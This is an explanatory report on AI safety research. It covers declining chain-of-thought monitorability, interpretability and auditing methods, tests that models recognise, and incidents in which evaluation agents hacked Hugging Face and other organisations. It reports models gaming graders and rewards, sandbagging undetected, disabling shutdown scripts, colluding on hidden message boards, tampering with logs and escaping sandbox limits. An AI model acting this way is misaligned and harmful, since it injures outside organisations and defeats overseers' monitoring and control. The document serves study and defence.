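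The gap did not close everywhere. On one set of health questions, OpenAI added a patient's opinion, which changed Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Researchers can detect this kind of influence by comparing many runs, but a monitor reading only one may have no evidence of it. Suppose an opinion raises the share of runs in which a model recommends a treatment from 40% to 60%. In two-thirds of the runs that recommend it, the model would have done so anyway, and its medical reasons may be sound. Astra's final answers to the health questions did acknowledge the added opinion more often than Sol's, so some of the information missing from the reasoning appeared in the answers instead.

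Astra's wording was also vaguer in some coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, though not necessarily deliberate concealment.

OpenAI also prevented Astra from writing any reasoning and found that it could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. The UK's AISI measured this ability on mathematics problems, graded by how long they take a person. Its results suggest that the length of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, puts Astra's figure at about 30 minutes and estimates that general progress alone would have brought it to between five and nine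 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. Since two companies that trained their models separately have had the same difficulty, a mistake specific to OpenAI is less likely to explain all of it.

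Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 100, and a monitor catches 80% of those runs without raising false alarms. About one in 500 of the runs it passes as clean will still contain misbehaviour. If a decline of this kind lowers the catch rate to 50%, the figure rises to about one in 200. The developer would then see fewer alerts and could easily mistake this for better behaviour. Astra's low rates of misbehaviour may be misleading for the same reason wherever a monitor had to rely on the chain of thought to detect it.

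### The dispute over recurrent depth

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer, and that the technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the few red lines in the industry. The reaction is described by Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*

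In a looped model, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block, perhaps several times, before the model writes anything. Take the network with 100 layers again. If a block of 20 layers runs four times, the model performs

80 + (4 × 20) = 160

layers' worth of computation for each token, and the 250-step problem needs two passes instead of three. If the block runs 100 times, the total is 2,080, and the model can finish the problem in one pass without writing down any of its working. The attraction is cost. Kahn cites studies in which looped models performed as well as standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

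If a model is designed to reason in activations instead of text, a developer can still record the intermediate results, but researchers can only partly interpret them. The design therefore removes evidence that a developer, an outside auditor or another AI model could have used.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which was released in 2023. That would put Astra much closer to the 160 layers in the example than to the 2,080. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not intend this. Kahn's article says looped models produce no readable text except the final answer, which is not true of Astra.

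Pachocki's reply reassured several critics about the model itself. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who had called the report very bad if true, called the clarification great news. Larsen and others still worried about where the technique might lead. A company that has built a loop can run it more times, and competitors may copy the design without the same restraint. About a year earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly urged the industry to preserve readable reasoning.

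There is also disagreement about how far the technique explains Astra's decline. OpenAI accepts that it had some effect but considers it small. The company is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. It has found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and that it correlates with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

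*astra is hard to monitor* argues that growing capability probably doesn't explain the whole fall, which was larger than earlier trends would suggest. Other possible causes it proposes include indirect training pressure and pre-training data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought. There is little direct evidence for any of these yet. OpenAI's explanation is arguably more worrying, because a company can abandon an architecture or correct a training mistake, but if reasoning becomes less readable simply because models get better, every developer will have the same problem.

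### What the method is still good for

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said their work would have been greatly undermined if the reasoning had been hidden in activations. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given the chain of thought performed substantially better than those given only actions.

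OpenAI argues that complex work still requires written steps. In its tests, it found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task depends on in text about something else. OpenAI concludes that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is a reasonable inference from the tests, but *astra is hard to monitor* points out that a harmful project can involve much written work that looks innocent, just as a conspirator might keep train times in a notebook that the police are free to read. Written steps help the developer detect a harmful plan only if the incriminating part has to appear in them.

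Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. If AISI's estimate is roughly right, that range now includes mathematics problems that would take a person half an hour. A developer that finds one model needs visible reasoning to cause a certain kind of harm therefore can't assume the same is true of the next model.

Monitoring a model's actions can reveal some of what its written reasoning leaves out. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive acts are obvious enough for a monitor to flag without reading the model's reasoning, and monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Such monitors are least useful for subtle failures, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, which can look like honest error. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected.

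Developers can rely more on an incriminating chain of thought than on a clean one. If a model writes that it plans to cheat and then cheats, the text is strong evidence of what happened. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it offers some reassurance on a long task that the model could not have done without writing out its reasoning, but very little on a short one.

Pachocki hopes to slow the decline by learning how different training objectives affect the text, and by training monitors that read activations as well as the text. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Its system card for Astra does not specify the limit.

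## How far researchers can read a model's internal computation

Any information that a model uses but leaves out of its chain of thought is still in its activations, but these are only numbers, tens of thousands at a time. The simplest methods for interpreting them look for one concept the researcher has already chosen, while the most ambitious try to trace the whole computation from question to answer.

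### Looking for one concept

A probe detects a single concept in a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recognises a test. The researcher writes some prompts that tell the model it is undergoing a test and matching prompts that don't, records the activations at one layer for both sets, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

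The result, v, is a list of numbers that shows which activations rise or fall when the concept is present. If a layer had only two activations, whose averages were (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, v would be (2, 0), and only the first activation would carry information about the concept. To score a new input, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry in v and adds up the results. A high score suggests the concept is present.

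The researcher can also use v to change what the model does, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. If the model's behaviour then changes as expected, the concept probably helps cause that behaviour.

Probes need very little computing power, but they find only what somebody thought to look for, and their quality depends on the examples used to train them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test made up of such admissions but would miss a model that deceives people strategically.

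### Splitting activations into features

To find concepts that nobody has listed, researchers need a way to divide activations into meaningful parts. Single neurons looked unsuitable because some respond to unrelated things. Cammarata describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

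A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this folding. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the first network's activations, h, from a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding h)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

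The second term penalizes the use of many features at once, so most of the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "chocolate in recipes". Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Some of the features it found in Sonnet seemed relevant to safety.

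The dictionary does not capture everything. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that if researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the rebuilt version, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage as a small rise in loss, which can understate it. In the earlier scaling-law example, a rise from 1.90 to 2.13 would cancel out a hundredfold increase in computing power. Dictionaries may have improved since 2024, but following a computation through the network requires dictionaries at several layers, and their errors can add up.

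Cammarata now thinks this detour was unnecessary. Researchers had based their view of superposition partly on InceptionV1, an old image model. They could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on the model's architecture and weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. If the same holds for frontier language models, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the losses that Bushnaq describes.

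### Tracing how an answer comes about

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one particular answer. Its nodes are features that were active on the prompt, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In the simplest form of the estimate,

contribution = strength of the feature × effect of one extra unit of strength

If each unit of a feature's strength raises the score of a possible answer by 0.5, a feature with a strength of 4 contributes 2 to that score. Researchers keep the largest contributions and discard the rest because the full graph would be far too big to read.

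Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to investigate an odd result from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user told the model to use a code tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's result, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

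The conversation alone does not show where the 491 came from. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question, so the model had calculated the answer before it called the tool. Its reply drew on both that earlier answer and a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output, but the earlier answer had more influence.

This explains the number well, but not why the model didn't mention the conflict, which an auditor would care about more. Another tool, which translates activations into text, gave a partial answer. References to deception and to an incorrect result appeared in that text only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They may well be right, but the model still misreported its work by not mentioning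 the discrepancy.

Each graph covers one answer to one prompt, and many are hard to interpret. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The researchers felt that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also leave out any features missing from the dictionaries used to build them.

### Two leading teams change course

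Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide a readable version of any activation and so make most other interpretability work much easier. The team found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately, but Nanda and colleagues write that they did not know how to interpret the improvement. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could tell how much a slightly smaller error improved understanding.

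The team learned more by testing whether the features were useful. It predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better than an ordinary probe on text unlike its training examples. This was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. But when researchers knew what they wanted to study, they did better by collecting examples of it. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

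By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and adopted what they call a pragmatic approach. They say that ambitious attempts, by their team and others, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, when large models act as agents in complex environments and reason at length. The team now picks a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first.

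One of its investigations needed no interpretability tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Reading the chain of thought will work less often as models write down less of their reasoning.

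In a 2025 podcast interview, Nanda, who leads the team, saw no realistic way to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". According to Wiblin, the interviewer, the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will crowd out deeper work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes more resources than testing behaviour but has to compete with it on the same short-term measures, so research survives by scoring well on those measures rather than by producing understanding. A reader of the DeepMind statement similarly commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights might come from undirected research and say that some of the field should continue it. But a company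 that must decide on a release next month can't wait for such insights, so it has good reason to judge methods by what they can do now.

A year later, Anthropic's team announced that it was also moving away from full explanations. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

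The two teams changed direction for different reasons. DeepMind's team stressed disappointing results, while Lindsey stresses demand for the research. Anthropic needs to catch problems that no longer show up in written reasoning, and it has had to explain several real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The change doesn't rule out Amodei's hope of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, since that doesn't strictly require a full explanation of the network. But Anthropic is no longer relying mainly on such an explanation to achieve it.

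Some newer tools are designed to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude has a kind of mental workspace for thoughts that don't appear in its output. The Jacobian lens, which the company developed in that research, identifies the concepts that activations at a middle layer represent by estimating how small changes in those activations would affect later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. This version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present it as preliminary.

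### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can't easily test their methods on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there is to find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues therefore planted a hidden objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked other researchers to discover it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the study, reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

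Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The fourth team, which failed, could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Sparse autoencoders were among the successful methods, but later work cast doubt on how much they had contributed. When Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model and failed with one trained on other text. The sparse autoencoders may have helped mainly as a way to search for documents that revealed the objective.

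A developer has its own training data, so this dependence may not matter before release. It would matter if a bad objective came from badly designed rewards or from hints scattered over many documents, because there would be no single document to find. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model it had trained to overtly sabotage the company. That is encouraging, but a model that hides its aims is harder to catch.

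### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues, who recount the case, say the rate dropped because the new model was much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass, not because Anthropic had solved alignment.

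Lindsey's team used steering to correct for this. While the model was taking the tests, the team subtracted a pattern of activations that represents evaluation awareness. Misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. If the model misbehaves 8% of the time when it suspects nothing, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, it must have recognised nearly all of the original tests to score 0%.

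The 8% is uncertain. Steering only partly removed the model's suspicion, so an entirely unsuspecting model might misbehave more often. It might also misbehave less often, because steering forces the network into a state it does not normally reach, which alone could make its behaviour worse. There is better support for the conclusion that the 0% was misleading, which is useful to a developer deciding how much to trust a test.

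In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said this case was a major influence on DeepMind's change in research direction. The case also illustrates the team's preference for simple methods. Steering worked at least as well here as sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, partly because they hoped sparse autoencoders would isolate concepts more cleanly.

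Researchers can check whether a steering effect comes from damage to the model by adding a random pattern of similar size and seeing whether it has the same effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment on Opus 4.6, in which a user asked for an odd number but the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of the reward with one of a penalty, it gave odd numbers much more often, and a random pattern had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

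### Translating activations into text

Most of these methods produce results that an expert must interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic's researchers introduced in May 2026, describes activations in ordinary sentences.

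An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a description of them. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises the average difference between the original activations, h, and the recovered ones, ĥ:

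error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers. If the description omits something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbaliser learns to include it. Humans don't have to supply correct descriptions, which matters because nobody knows what those would be.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

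FVE = 1 − (error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and a score of 1 is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out 20–40% of the variation.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or readable. Two copies of the same model could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries of text written by another Claude model and included a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with these altered descriptions, which suggests most of the information is in the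 ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

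### What the translations added to an audit

The most practical success in the audit of Opus 4.6 concerned a fault in early versions, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to explain the Russian reply, because the translations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the translations consistently mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

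The model seemed fixated on subtle clues to the user's native language, so the researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. A good engineer might have guessed the cause without an NLA, but the NLA's translations showed the team what to look for.

A translation can also reveal a motive. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and labelled its program "No_macro_used=True". In the translations, but not in its written output, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the label as a way to mislead it.

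The audit's findings on evaluation awareness show both how much the method can add and how rough it is. The researchers translated the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response. They counted the model as aware if even one translation referred to a test. This rule makes false alarms more likely, because if one translation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake among 50 would be

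1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

The rule flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of the responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by presenting a chemistry exam question as a request from someone in a laboratory, the measure fell or stayed the same each time. Several of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but together the checks are good evidence that NLAs detect something real.

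The translations can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, they indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and even translations right next to a written mention of the test failed to reflect it. An auditor who finds no sign of awareness in the translations therefore can't conclude that the model was unaware.

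### Testing the translator on a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model with the planted objective. This time they trained the NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents about the Oxford study. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

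Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found translations that described it as an instance of known reward-model biases. Some translations named the fictional Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. They did not reliably help in any combination.

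NLAs also improved the results of agents that had all of the training data. But agents that could search only the pre-training text did well without any internal readings, since they soon found the Oxford documents, and an NLA was almost a distraction for them. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a strange habit they had already noticed in the model with its cause. They did not help agents find significantly more of these habits.

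Success also depended on choosing the right layer. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not that idea. An auditor looking for an unknown objective in an ordinary model would have no earlier research to guide the choice of layer. The model was also small, and its objective came from documents that name and describe it, which may make the objective unusually easy to put into words.

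The greatest weakness of NLAs is that their translations can contain fabricated claims. For a text about Korean historical records, a translation might mention a chronicle that the text never names. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. Further training did not noticeably reduce the errors. The researchers therefore use translations mainly to form hypotheses, which they test by other means, as they did with the attribution graph for 491.

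The verbaliser is also a black box. Because it is a capable language model, it could make inferences from an activation that the original model never made, and researchers cannot trace which part of the activation led to which sentence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* cites both problems as reasons why NLAs fail even as a way to understand models. That conclusion seems too harsh, since NLAs have led researchers to real faulty training data, but the problems are fair objections to relying on a translation alone. Some dangerous information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to state the input that triggers it, even though other methods can detect the trigger.

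Finally, NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for an openly available model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so explaining a full 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, which is around the practical limit. Explaining 50,000 such transcripts would take 250 billion. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to read, and they usually pick those where the model has already done something odd.

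### Which questions now have answers

The third premise of the argument that developers cannot manage risks in advance is that they don't know how their models produce behaviour. Researchers can now sometimes explain a model's particular action after the fact, especially if they can reproduce it and test the explanation with a second method. They can also often tell whether a concept they have named is active in the model, and whether its activity rises or falls when conditions change. Both are advances over relying only on the model's descriptions of itself.

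But to rule out a harm, a developer needs to know what the model will not do in untested situations. An explanation of why it wrote 491 in one case does not show this, and a search that finds no hidden objective is weak evidence unless the developer knows how often the search would miss one. The auditing game gives a success rate for one planted objective in one small model, but nobody has a comparable figure for objectives that arise by accident in a frontier model. The premise still holds on the fairer reading, which requires only enough knowledge of the mechanism to rule out dangerous behaviour.

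Internal readings have done more to weaken the fourth premise, that developers lack tests resembling real use. Anthropic made its existing tests somewhat more like real use by suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, which did not require explaining what determines whether the model misbehaves. It could do the same with another model it understood no better, if it could find the right pattern to suppress.

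It is unclear whether reading a model's internal computation has ever decided a release. Anthropic released both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after the audits. The accounts by Nanda and colleagues and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe readings that exposed a misleading test score and helped explain faults, but neither mentions a release that the company delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a reading. A reading could still have influenced private discussions, and faults that developers repair during training never become reasons to stop a release.

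Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. They advise using the results only for comparisons, because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Developers could therefore reasonably investigate if the rate doubled from one model to the next, but they do not yet have a sound basis for choosing a rate at which to stop a release.

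## Harm before release, in testing and internal use

Developers test a model and inspect its activations mainly to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against treating release as the start of the danger, because a powerful model can cause harm as soon as it exists. Thieves may steal the weights, staff may misuse the model, or the model may take harmful actions by itself while the company is training or using it. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must keep secure long before anyone turns them into a product.

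A company can switch a model off to stop staff misusing it or an agent misbehaving, but the model can still be stolen, because a thief needs only the weights. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure the weights before training anything stronger, monitor what their models do inside the company, and tell the public how they manage these risks, even for models they do not release.

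METR gave dramatic examples of what a model might do by itself: sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company, and recruiting human supporters. Eighteen months later, a model that OpenAI never meant to release did serious harm for the more ordinary reason that it was trying to pass a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. In July 2026, the company ran both models on ExploitGym, where an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that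 supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

OpenAI had already had trouble with this service. In May, during training, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach began leaving each other notes on it. By 26 May, agents had also used it to get onto the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

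On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and let the hacking evaluations resume on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or grasp its importance.

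The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw and set up a new message board. OpenAI later brought in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by the end of 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments.

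On 10 July, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking for material there about their test. About 700 of them joined the attack. Over the next three days they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took production passwords and downloaded private code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, after an alert about its own network, where agents had meanwhile gained control of a research cluster.

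The attack did not even help the agents cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags from public information. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which was largely why they searched Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags they had.

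Broken tasks seem to have started much of this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and by the benchmark authors' estimate, 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

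OpenAI already had monitors reading models' chains of thought in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is favourable because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff had an alert, found its cause and let the run continue.

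### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought. They were most confident that many agents recognised they were overstepping their limits. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

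The agents' reasons are less certain. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wrote that they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An agent could have several reasons. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

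The investigators used other AI agents to produce these counts, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long and no person could have read them all in time. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and uncritically accepting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also had no time to check the classification of reasons in detail.

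Some of the evidence had been altered too. The agents developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such substitutions. All the substitutions the investigators found were small, obvious trials. They looked for subtler alterations and found none, but well-hidden ones could have escaped them. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless those logs are a separate record. As far as the chains of thought show, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. They showed no sign of seeking to alter the chains of thought, which is some reason to trust what the chains of thought show.

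The biggest gap was that Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A transcript records what an agent wrote before it acted, but to find out what made it act, an investigator would want to rerun the model from the same point with something changed, for instance without the other agents' messages, and see whether it still attacked. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

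OpenAI investigated the training and identified four contributing patterns: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and earned a high score, so the training reinforced this behaviour. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack, and the trend alone doesn't support a much stronger claim.

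An experiment at Anthropic provides better evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can produce this sort of behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model without this training misbehaved less. The experiment can't show that rewarded cheating caused the behaviour at OpenAI.

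### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the evaluations.

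Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, where 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped.

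A longer inquiry found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic also reran its models from points in the transcripts with the evidence changed, which nobody could do with OpenAI's model. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model carried on in most reruns, so its original decision to stop now looked like luck. Opus 4.7 responded more to the evidence, and attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

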